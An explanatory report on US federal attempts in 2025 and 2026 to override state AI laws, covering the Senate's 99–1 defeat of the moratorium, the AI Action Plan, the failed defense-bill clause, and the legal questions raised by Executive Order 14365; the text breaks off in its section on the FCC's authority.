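# Federal efforts to override state AI laws after the 2025 moratorium failed, and the executive order of December 2025

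## The failed moratorium and the July 2025 AI Action Plan

Under federal preemption, federal law overrides state law. During 2025 the Trump administration and its allies in Congress tried several times to use it, or to get the same result by other means, against the artificial intelligence (AI) laws that states had begun to pass. The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium on enforcing these laws, which the Senate struck from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. Three weeks later the White House published "America's AI Action Plan", which included two instructions aimed at state AI rules. Republicans in Congress then tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill in November, and President Trump signed an executive order on the subject on 11 December. The route mattered because only some parts of the federal government can override a state law.

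### Who can displace a state law

The Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", overriding any conflicting state constitution or statute. *Federal Preemption*, a Congressional Research Service primer by Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), distinguishes two forms of preemption. In express preemption, a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law. In implied preemption, a court infers the displacement from the federal law's structure and purpose. The court may find federal regulation so pervasive that it leaves states no room to regulate, as with nuclear safety. It may also find a conflict, either because nobody could obey both laws or because the state law is an obstacle to Congress's goals. In both forms, judges look for Congress's purpose. They have at times also presumed that Congress did not mean to override the states' traditional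 powers over health, safety and welfare, though Adkins and colleagues note that the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently.

A federal agency can also preempt state law through its regulations, but generally only where Congress has given it the power to regulate the matter. The president has no general power to preempt state law. An executive order announces policy and directs federal officials, but it cannot by itself preempt a state AI law (Bullock 2025, *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*).

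The Supreme Court rejected a similar attempt by a president in *Medellin v. Texas* (2008). The International Court of Justice had ruled that 51 Mexican nationals, convicted in state courts without being told of their right to contact their consulate, were entitled to a review of their cases. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum directing state courts to give effect to that ruling, but Texas refused. The Supreme Court sided with Texas, holding that a president's authority "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself" and that the treaties involved were not domestic law unless Congress passed legislation to carry them out. A president acting against state AI laws would have a weaker legal basis than Bush, who could cite ratified treaties and the president's role in foreign affairs.

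Ted Cruz, who led the push for the moratorium as a senator in 2025, had argued *Medellín v. Texas* for the state when he was its solicitor general. In *Defending U.S. Sovereignty, Separation of Powers, and Federalism in Medellín v. Texas*, Cruz (2010) wrote that the Constitution gives no president the power "to unilaterally set aside state laws with which he or she disagrees". He argued that if Texas had lost, state environmental laws, limits on damages and marriage laws could have been at risk from a president who disliked them.

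### The defeat of the moratorium

On 22 May 2025 the House passed, by 215 to 214, a budget bill that would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". Late changes exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties, IAPP reported. The Senate's Byrd Rule bars provisions that are mainly non-budgetary from this type of bill, so Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a funding condition. States would have to observe a "temporary pause" to be eligible for additional money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays states to extend internet access. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* puts the additional money at $500 million. The Senate's parliamentarian accepted this version, but 17 Republican governors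 and 40 state attorneys general opposed it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that cut the period to five years and exempted certain state laws. According to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, the deal collapsed during a 27-hour voting session, and Blackburn joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in an amendment to remove the provision. The amendment passed 99–1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed. Trump signed the budget bill without the moratorium on 4 July.

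### What the states were regulating

Estimates of how much state law was at stake vary widely. PYMNTS reported that an official of the National Conference of State Legislatures put the number at about 100 laws enacted in 2025 out of roughly 1,000 bills. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* lists 144 laws out of 1,208 bills, up from 99 laws the year before. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* lists only 20 laws out of 210 bills.

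The figures differ partly because the first dates from before the end of the year, but mostly because the two organisations define AI laws differently. MultiState, which tracks legislation for clients, includes study committees, budget items that reward investment in AI, and laws on self-driving cars and facial recognition. The Future of Privacy Forum counted only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) breaks down the 136 laws that the firm had found by 21 November. Of these, 65 dealt with deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), 19 bound only public bodies, and 26 imposed no duties on anyone. The remaining 26 placed specific duties on private developers or users of AI, and most of those were narrow, such as rules for health insurers or therapy chatbots.

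Most of the argument was about two laws. The first, Colorado's AI Act of 2024, covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a school place, health care, housing or insurance. It required companies that build or use such systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on protected characteristics. Companies also had to keep extensive records and notify consumers. Governor Jared Polis, the Democrat who signed the act, soon urged legislators to revise or delay it. In 2025 they failed to agree on a revision and moved the starting date from February to June 2026, and they later repealed the act. Other states considered about a dozen broad bills on businesses' use of AI in 2025, but none enacted a law on Colorado's model. Virginia came closest, but its Republican governor vetoed the bill.

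California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, applies to far fewer companies. It covers large developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Each developer must publish a framework describing how it applies national and international standards and industry best practice to those models. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024. Bullock, who thinks Colorado's act is a bad law, regards SB 53 as light-touch because every frontier developer already writes and publishes the kind of safety protocols it requires.

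### One national rule or fifty

Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, made the most familiar argument for preemption to Fortune (2025), saying that AI crosses state borders, that trade between states is a federal matter under the Constitution, and that "you can't have a patchwork of 50 states". Lawyers have made the same argument about other industries for decades. A company that sells one product nationwide may face overlapping or contradictory rules, and a federal agency can gather technical expertise that a state legislature or a jury lacks. The moratorium was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), and the White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it. It also had some sympathy outside the Republican party. According to Bullock, Polis was willing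 to support broad preemption to get rid of Colorado's own act.

Defenders of state action answer that states can test different policies, that citizens have more influence over a state legislature than over Congress, and that state courts compensate people whom federal rules overlook. In 2025 they could point to existing laws such as Tennessee's, which had protected musicians from AI copies of their voices since 2024. Tennessee's Senator Blackburn was one of the moratorium's main opponents. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell cited state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. Axios (2025) reported that Republican senators who objected valued their own states' AI rules and disliked putting popular internet grants at risk. Brookings (2025) stressed that state attorneys general can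 use existing anti-discrimination law against harmful AI systems while federal oversight is missing.

The moratorium's greatest weakness was that it would have suspended state enforcement for ten years without putting federal AI standards in its place. The argument for uniformity assumes that Congress will supply a uniform rule, and the argument from expertise assumes that a federal agency will be in charge, but the moratorium provided neither. Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) cites a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen that it would have blocked at least 200 state laws on automation. A senator could therefore favour one national standard and still vote to remove the moratorium. Cantwell described the vote as a chance to write a federal framework that still protected consumers.

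Few of the 2025 laws placed duties on private companies, so the existing patchwork also seems smaller than the headline totals suggest. The better case for preemption was about the laws states might pass next. State legislators introduced 634 AI bills in 2024 and nearly twice as many in 2025, and a single large state can shape how a company behaves everywhere if running two versions of a product costs too much.

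### The Action Plan's two instructions

The White House released the Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Its summary page, *America's AI Action Plan*, divides the policy into three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy. The passage on the states comes near the start, in the first pillar's section on removing red tape. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), states a general position and then lists recommended actions.

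The first of the two relevant actions directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending for the president, to work with agencies that run "AI-related discretionary funding programs", in which the agency has some choice about who receives grants. Those agencies are to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when making awards, and to limit funding if the state's rules "may hinder the effectiveness of that funding or award". All of this is to be "consistent with applicable law".

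The other action is for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcast services, to evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with its ability to carry out its duties under the Communications Act of 1934. If the FCC found such interference, it might try to preempt the rules, but the plan calls only for the evaluation.

The AI Action Plan says that AI-related federal money should not go to states with "burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds", but that the federal government should also not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". This position was more modest than the moratorium because it left every state law in force and, at least on paper, accepted that some state regulation of AI was legitimate.

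### What the plan left open

The White House did not define a prudent law or a burdensome one. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump Plan Thwarting State AI Laws to Spur Preemption Fights* (2025), Eric Null of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called the wording "all very vague". He expected Colorado's act to fail a federal review, but the standing of narrower laws such as Tennessee's was unclear. It is also unclear who would decide, since OMB leads but each agency makes its own awards. The funding instruction does not list offending laws or give states a procedure for contesting a judgment against them.

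It was just as unclear which funds were at stake, a question that analysts at the research firm Forrester and at Consumer Reports both raised in TechTarget's *White House AI plan places scrutiny on state AI laws*. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, said the threat was "pretty narrow" if the phrase covered only grants that are really about AI, but "a much larger cudgel" if officials stretched it to include something like broadband money. Senators had already fought over broadband money in June, when Cantwell accused Cruz of holding the whole $42 billion program hostage. In Bullock's reading, the final drafts endangered only the broadband money of states that chose to accept a share of the new $500 million. The executive order of December 2025 later named broadband money explicitly.

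The breadth of the threat also affects its legality. Congress can attach conditions to federal money, and a state that accepts the money accepts the terms, somewhat as in a contract. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union argued that this is fair only if the state knows the terms in advance, so adding AI conditions to existing grants could raise serious constitutional problems. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, said conditions on new money for AI infrastructure would be easier to defend. The plan's wording also fits AI-related grants better than others, because an agency is supposed to ask whether a state's rules would make a particular award less effective. State AI rules could plausibly do that to a grant for using AI in hospitals, but it is hard to see how they would affect a grant for a bridge.

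The FCC had a harder problem, because there was no legal precedent for it to regulate AI directly. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, said after the plan came out that the agency was "taking a look" at whether the Communications Act gave it that power. Venzke noted that the FCC has no authority over social media, which makes it difficult to find authority over AI. Goodman said the agency might have some authority in a few areas, such as state rules on labelling AI-generated content in broadcast election advertisements, or state limits on where companies may build AI-related telecommunications equipment. Neither example would cover Colorado's act or SB 53.

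There is little sign that any state lost a grant in 2025 because of the funding instruction. In his survey of the legal position that December, Bullock treated withholding money over AI laws as something agencies might attempt in future, and drew his comparison from transportation grants and immigration enforcement. The threat could still deter legislators, who could not know in the autumn of 2025 which grants their state might lose if they passed an AI bill. Bullock thought that poorer, Republican-led states would be more easily deterred than California or New York.

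### Bills and consultations before November

Much of the other federal activity in these months concerned federal rules. In the Action Plan, the White House instructed its Office of Science and Technology Policy to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI, and to work with agencies on the answers. Cruz's SANDBOX Act, proposed in September 2025, would allow the government to suspend federal rules that AI companies identified as obstacles to developing or deploying their systems, but neither it nor the Action Plan's instruction would have changed any state law.

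Cruz also published a "legislative framework" for AI with the bill. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, reported that the framework included the idea of a ban on state AI laws and that Cruz had pledged to reintroduce it. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where the moratorium began, also promised to keep trying. After the Senate vote, he said, "Hopefully we're gonna have to have state preemption in the end." Neither he nor Cruz had a bill that could carry the proposal through both chambers.

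## The November 2025 attempt to use the annual defense bill

In November 2025, supporters of preemption turned to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets policy for the armed forces. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, and members often attach unrelated measures to it because few want to vote against the military. The House and Senate first pass separate versions. Party leaders and the heads of the two Armed Services committees then negotiate a single text, and both chambers vote on it as a whole. A clause added during those negotiations can become law without its own hearing or vote.

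Neither chamber's version contained AI preemption, as MacKenzie noted in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that campaigned against the clause. Supporters of preemption therefore had to get it into the negotiated text or offer it as a separate amendment when the bill reached the floor in December. Lima-Strong (2025) described the amendment option in *It’s Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*.

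Unlike the budget bill, the defense bill was not subject to the Byrd Rule, so the clause could override state laws directly instead of working through broadband grants. But the defense bill, like most legislation, needed 60 votes in the Senate, while the budget bill had needed only a simple majority. Republicans held 53 seats, so even if they all agreed, they would have needed at least seven votes from outside their party.

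### From Scalise's disclosure to the concession

On Monday 17 November, Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, told Punchbowl News that the House was "looking at" putting language overriding state AI laws into the defense bill (the NDAA). That evening Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, called it "a poison pill" and promised to block it. On Tuesday evening President Trump backed Scalise in a Truth Social post, demanding "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" and telling Congress to "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill" (reproduced in Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

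The lobbying had begun before the post. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025), Scalise and the White House adviser David Sacks were leading the drive, mainly to stop regulation in New York and California. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Meta, OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had all argued for a federal standard that would override state rules. Belanger (2025), in *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, cites a Forbes estimate of $150 million for lobbying by both sides in the wider dispute over state AI laws. Donors to Leading the Future, the main group against state laws, included the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. ARI, on the other side, received money from donors concerned with AI safety.

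Meanwhile, a draft executive order against state AI laws leaked. The Hill (2025) reported that House Republican leaders urged the White House to delay the order while they tried to get the clause through Congress.

The clause was in trouble within days. Axios' *Republicans ready new proposal to block state AI laws* (2025) called it "a long shot" because the leaders of both Armed Services committees were wary of it. Everett (2025) wrote in *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* that the White House and its allies kept pushing through the Thanksgiving recess, but congressional leaders would not let a fight over AI sink the defense bill. Adams (2025), in *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA*, quoted Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, as saying that the idea had "lost its momentum" and lacked support. On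 2 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, described both sides as "kind of dug in". Later that day Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place for this to fit" and said supporters were "looking at other places". The final text, which congressional leaders released on 7 December, did not restrict state AI laws.

### What the clause would have done

Supporters never published a text. MacKenzie complained in November that they had released nothing about the clause's scope or length, and on 4 December Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) still described the wording as unclear. Belanger called the measure a ten-year block on state laws, a figure that may have carried over from the ten-year ban the House had passed in May. It appears that several drafts were circulating and that none had won agreement.

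Those drafts apparently differed widely. On 20 November, sources told Axios of proposals ranging from "a limited preemption model" to language that mirrored California's major new AI law, SB 53. Insurance Journal reported that some versions would have replaced state rules with a narrow set of federal standards. A federal copy of SB 53 would have applied California's duties for frontier developers nationwide, which a moratorium alone would not have done.

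Opponents mostly argued against the bare moratorium. On 19 November more than 200 organisations signed *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), which warned that a company could deliberately design an algorithm that caused foreseeable harm and still escape accountability. That would have depended on how the clause treated general laws, such as those on negligence and discrimination. The signatories could not check this, and supporters had no text to reassure them with.

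The compromise that drew the most attention involved children's online safety. In late November the House Energy and Commerce Committee announced a hearing on 19 child-safety bills, including a version of the Kids Online Safety Act. *Don't Let Big Tech Hold America's Kids Hostage* (Toscano and Hayden, 2025) cites a Politico Pro report that congressional insiders widely saw the bills as a way to get child-safety advocates to stop opposing preemption. This evidence is second-hand, and Toscano and Hayden both opposed the preemption clause. It shows how people interpreted the timing but doesn't establish that anyone made a formal offer.

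The offer, if it was one, was weak because the House had removed the act's "duty of care", which would have required social media companies to design their platforms with children's wellbeing in mind. Senator Blackburn, who had spent years on the Senate version, publicly rejected the House version. But by June 2026 she was openly negotiating such a trade with the White House, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

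### The opposition

State legislators sent Congress a joint letter on 24 November. It had 280 signatories at its release, according to MLex's *280 US state lawmakers say Congress shouldn't preempt their AI laws* (2025). MacKenzie reported in *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* that ARI soon put the total at more than 290, from 43 states. The party breakdown of 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent adds up to the earlier 280, but Republicans made up more than a third of the signatories on either count.

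A day later the National Association of Attorneys General sent a letter on behalf of 36 attorneys general, from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, including the attorney general of Louisiana, Scalise's state. They argued that blocking state laws before national standards existed "risks disastrous consequences for our communities" (Insurance Journal, *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws*, 2025). They did not object to federal regulation and offered to help Congress write it.

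California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further in a separate letter on 21 November, writing that any federal AI law should be "a floor, not a ceiling" (California Attorney General, 2025). Under floor preemption, a federal minimum overrides weaker state rules and leaves stronger ones in force. That would not give companies the single national rule they wanted, since California could still require more of them than Texas did. Agreement that Congress should regulate AI would therefore have left much of the dispute unresolved.

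Unions objected to losing state protections for workers and to the legislative process. The AFL-CIO (2025), a federation of 64 unions representing nearly 15 million people, wrote to House members on 20 November. A day earlier, the dockworkers' union ILWU (2025) had complained that such a large provision was being handled "under severe time pressure" and without open debate. Faith groups joined on 24 November with a letter from 43 leaders, including some from the National Association of Evangelicals (MacKenzie, *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption*). Whistleblower organisations followed on 2 December with *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025).

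In a letter on 20 November, Massachusetts senators Markey and Warren (2025) asked their Democratic colleagues to vote against the entire defense bill if it contained the moratorium. Because the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, Democrats could have blocked it by voting together. In the House, the Congressional Progressive Caucus officially opposed the moratorium after a supermajority of its members voted to do so.

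Republican opponents mostly defended the right of states to make their own laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a representative from Georgia, wrote on 20 November that "Federalism must be preserved". Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, a longstanding critic of large technology companies, welcomed Scalise's concession and called the clause "a terrible provision", Quartz reported. The clause could also override laws in Republican states. Adams cited Texas, which had legislated on AI that censors viewpoints and on the harvesting of personal data. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida opposed the clause too, although he had not signed the June letter from 17 Republican governors (Ivey, Dunleavy and colleagues, 2025). Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas had signed it, and news reports still counted her as an opponent in November. But when Adams asked about the clause, Sanders's office praised Trump's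 leadership on AI and did not repeat the objection. Opposing a ban on state AI laws had become harder for Republicans after Trump publicly asked for one.

### The supporters' case

Trump's main argument was that without a single standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race". Supporters of the moratorium had said the same in the summer. Cheddar quoted Ryan Fournier, the chairman of Students for Trump, who wrote that it would stop California and New York "from handing our future to Communist China". In December, Scalise argued that a patchwork of state limits could drive away AI investment that the United States wanted to attract. Both arguments assume that state laws cost AI companies enough to slow them down.

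Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, disputed that assumption. The act, then awaiting the governor's decision, would require large developers to submit safety assessments and disclose risks. Bores told Belanger that even industry groups lobbying against it had reported that a technology giant would need to hire only one more person to comply. His account comes from the bill's own author and covers only that bill, so it does not settle what a smaller company would pay to follow many different state laws. But it weakens the argument about China, because the RAISE Act and SB 53 apply to the large developers that compete most directly with Chinese laboratories. The cost argument for preemption is stronger for laws like Colorado's, which reached ordinary businesses that use AI.

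### Why it failed

Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* puts the lack of a federal standard first among its explanations. Scalise and Cruz had twice asked for preemption without offering meaningful federal rules in return, which united people who agree on little else, from Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon to Senator Bernie Sanders. Toscano and Hayden's position supports this explanation, since they opposed the clause but wrote that narrow preemption might be appropriate in a separate bill that set a federal standard. Some of the drafts did contain federal rules, but these could hardly win over critics who were unable to read them. The secrecy probably made the opposition broader than a published compromise would have, but it cannot be the main cause, because the moratorium's text was public in the summer and the Senate still voted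 99–1 to remove it.

Opponents credited public pressure. ARI's president, Brad Carson, said that the rushed attempt had "activated a movement that clapped back" (MacKenzie, *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*). Polls showed more opposition than support. For the Institute for Family Studies' *Poll*, YouGov asked voters in November about adding to "a military spending bill" a provision "that would block states from regulating artificial intelligence". It found 57% opposed, 19% in favour and 24% unsure. Among Trump voters, 43% were opposed, 25% in favour and 32% unsure. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) gives the overall sample size as 1,000.

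The institute campaigned against preemption, and its poll question mentioned neither a federal standard nor competition with China. Some respondents may also have disliked the use of a military bill more than the policy. Still, the results were close to those from June, when the Institute for Family Studies found 55% of voters against the moratorium and 18% for it. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* had earlier reported that 59% of voters, including half of Republicans, opposed the ten-year ban. Public opinion had barely changed, and it had not stopped the House from passing the ban in May. It made it safer for Republicans who already had doubts to vote no, but it does not explain why the clause failed when it did.

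Senate rules and divisions among Republicans explain more. Blackburn's break with Cruz, which sank the moratorium in July, came partly from a long fight for children's online safety laws (Axios, 2025). The reported drafts of the November clause did not rely on broadband grants, yet Republicans still objected, which suggests that the threat to those grants was a secondary problem in July. This time supporters also needed Democratic votes, and they had to persuade Armed Services leaders whose priority was to pass a defense bill. Supporters hoped that attaching the clause to a must-pass bill would make it hard to vote against, but this also gave those leaders a strong reason to drop the clause once Democrats threatened to oppose the whole bill.

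## The executive order of 11 December 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", four days after congressional leaders released a defense bill without AI preemption. Because a president cannot override state laws on his own, the order directs federal officials to sue states, list the laws the administration objects to, withhold grants, and look for authority in existing statutes to preempt state laws. The Action Plan had already suggested using grants and the FCC, but it set no deadlines.

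The opening section of *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order's official text in the Federal Register, gives the administration's reasons. Trump repeated his earlier arguments about foreign competition and a patchwork of state rules, adding that the patchwork is hardest on start-ups. He also complained that some states make companies build "ideological bias" into their models and that some regulate beyond their own borders. The order later presents a legal theory for each of the complaints about bias and borders, but not for the one about the patchwork, because variation between states is not in itself unconstitutional.

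### Instructions and deadlines

| Section | Who must act | Task | Deadline | Depends on the Commerce list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court | 30 days (10 January 2026) | No |
| 4 | Commerce Secretary | Publish an evaluation that identifies "onerous" state AI laws | 90 days (11 March 2026) | This is the list |
| 5(a) | Commerce Secretary | Issue a notice denying non-deployment BEAD funds to states with listed laws | 90 days (11 March 2026) | Yes |
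| 5(b) | All agencies | Determine whether they can attach AI conditions to discretionary grants | None | Partly |
| 6 | FCC chairman | Open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard that would preempt state laws | 90 days after the list appears | Yes |
| 7 | FTC chairman | Explain when federal law preempts state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs" | 90 days (11 March 2026) | No |
| 8 | Two White House advisers | Prepare a legislative recommendation for a national framework | None | No |

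Only states with laws on the Commerce Department's list lose their non-deployment funds, the BEAD broadband money left over once a state has paid for its network projects. The FCC's 90 days start only once Commerce publishes the list. The task force can sue over any state AI law that the attorney general considers unlawful, listed or not. Agencies reviewing their grants can object to a law because Commerce has listed it, because the task force has challenged it, or because it conflicts with the order's policy.

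That one-sentence policy calls for "a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". Trump did not define "onerous" any further. The laws Commerce lists stay in force. The list must include at least those that require models to alter truthful outputs, and those that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution.

If a state already has a law that conflicts with the policy, an agency may be able to ask the state for a binding promise not to enforce that law while it receives the grant. This would resemble the "temporary pause" that Cruz proposed in June, except that agencies would negotiate with each state separately.

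The order gives Sacks, as the president's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, a formal role in every instruction except the broadband notice. Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025) reported in November that he would be involved in most of the agency work.

### From the leaked draft to the signed text

The leaked draft was dated 19 November and had a blunter title, "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy". Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* first published the full draft, and a user of the online forum LessWrong copied its text in *Rumored Trump EO*. The White House then apparently paused the order, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). Bullock found the signed version "virtually identical" in substance to the draft.

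The main change in tone was that the White House removed the draft's criticism of California's SB 53 and kept only the criticism of Colorado's act. The draft had described SB 53, without giving its number, as a "complex and burdensome" law based on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risk. It had blamed such laws on advocates of "a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". Bullock thought the change reduced the chance that the administration would target SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable". SB 53 still looked exposed, because it is mainly a disclosure law and the FCC was to consider a standard that would preempt conflicting disclosure laws.

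The White House also added exceptions in section 8(b). The legislative recommendation must not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, AI computing and data centres (apart from general permitting reforms), state governments' own purchase and use of AI, or "other topics as shall be determined".

These exceptions limit only what Sacks and his fellow adviser Michael Kratsios may recommend to Congress. Sections 3 to 7 contain no such exceptions. The attorney general could therefore sue a state over a law protecting children from chatbots, and Commerce could put that law on its list and withhold broadband money because of it. Some conservative commentators replied that officials would leave child-safety laws alone even without an instruction to do so. Bullock doubted that such a policy would last, since states could rewrite many of the laws the White House most dislikes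 so that they count as child-safety laws.

### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states. Courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against or unduly burden that trade, even where Congress has passed no law. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, a September 2025 paper by Perault and Ramaswamy published by Andreessen Horowitz, argued that this rule stops states from passing sweeping AI laws to fill a gap left by Congress. Transformer noticed that the draft order closely resembled the paper's argument.

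The main obstacle is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of tightly confined pigs, wherever the farm was. The producers conceded that the law burdened Californian and outside farmers equally, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law*. But they argued that it controlled business in other states and that its costs outweighed its benefits to Californians. The court rejected both arguments and held that a state law is not invalid merely because it has large effects outside the state.

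The balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) survived the pork producers' case. Under that test, a court can strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm memo written for the industry group American Innovators Network, reports that three justices wanted to abandon the test and six kept it. Four would have let the claim go ahead because the producers alleged that compliance raised the cost of a pig by more than $13, or 9.2%. The majority answered that farmers could change all their barns, keep a separate supply for California, or stop selling there.

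Arnold & Porter concluded in a memo that a challenger to a state AI law now has to show more than compliance costs. The most vulnerable law would be one that a company cannot escape by leaving the state or making a separate version of its product. The memo's hypothetical example is a law that regulates any AI tool used in the state, even if the developer never offered it there and has no control over how it arrived.

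Most AI services are easier to separate by state than that. The essay *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that courts were hostile to state internet laws around 2000 because websites could not tell where their users were. Companies can now locate users and switch features on or off by state. This works well for rules on how a chatbot behaves but less well for rules on how a company develops a model, since it may train one model for the whole country. An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation's online forum argues that *Ross* does not protect laws by which one state imposes its preferences on people elsewhere. SB 53 does not clearly do this, because several of the largest developers are based in California, and a state has stronger authority to regulate conduct within its borders.

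The balancing test also requires evidence, and Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argue in *The Evidence Gap* that judges almost never have the data to compare a law's costs and benefits properly. That mostly hurts the side bringing the case, which has to show that the burden is clearly excessive. The federal government may also have trouble establishing standing. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues One Rule Executive Order to Curb State AI Regulation*, states are likely to challenge it on this point because these suits have traditionally come from businesses that could show a concrete economic loss.

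### Existing federal law and "truthful outputs"

The task force may also argue that existing federal regulations preempt a state law, but there is little federal AI regulation for state laws to conflict with. Bullock added that companies facing heavy compliance costs could bring such a case themselves. He knew of none that had done so against the best-known state laws.

The FTC's policy statement is an attempt to find a conflict between state AI laws and the FTC Act, an older statute that bans unfair and deceptive business practices. Its obvious target is Colorado's act. The administration argues that a model trained to avoid unequal results for different groups may have to give false answers, so a state law requiring such training would force companies to deceive their customers.

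The theory fits poorly with the wording of both laws. Colorado prohibited only "unlawful" differential treatment or impact and did not require any false output. Under FTC precedent, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, so a company could avoid deception by explaining how its system works. Bullock found no case in which the FTC had used the ban on deception to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law. A policy statement generally cannot preempt state law on its own, though companies could cite it in court.

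The attorney general may also challenge laws that are "otherwise unlawful", which allows suits based on other legal theories. When the Justice Department later joined a lawsuit against Colorado's act, it relied on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

### Compelled disclosure

The administration has a more promising argument against laws like SB 53 under the First Amendment, because a state that makes a company publish information is regulating the company's speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests a court might apply. The most lenient covers "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures, and most laws pass it. A stricter test for commercial speech asks whether the law directly advances a substantial public interest without going further than necessary. For other compelled speech, the state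 must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses.

A case about another California law, AB 2013, shows how uncertain the choice of test has become. The law requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's xAI sued, and on 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. But he applied the middle test instead of the lenient one, and wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. That court has already blocked California laws that required social media companies to report on hate speech and misinformation, and required online services to assess risks to children.

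In those cases the court objected to making companies give opinions on contested subjects. SB 53 is easier to defend where it requires developers to publish the safety procedures they follow, and harder to defend where it requires them to make judgments about catastrophic risk. A broad victory for the companies could also create problems for the administration, because the federal disclosure standard that Trump asked the FCC to consider would compel speech too.

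### The FCC's authority

Before the order, FCC chairman Carr had set out a legal theory for preempting state AI laws. In Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025), he cited section 253 of the Communications Act, which lets the agency override state rules that effectively prohibit a telecommunications service, and section 332, which covers mobile services.

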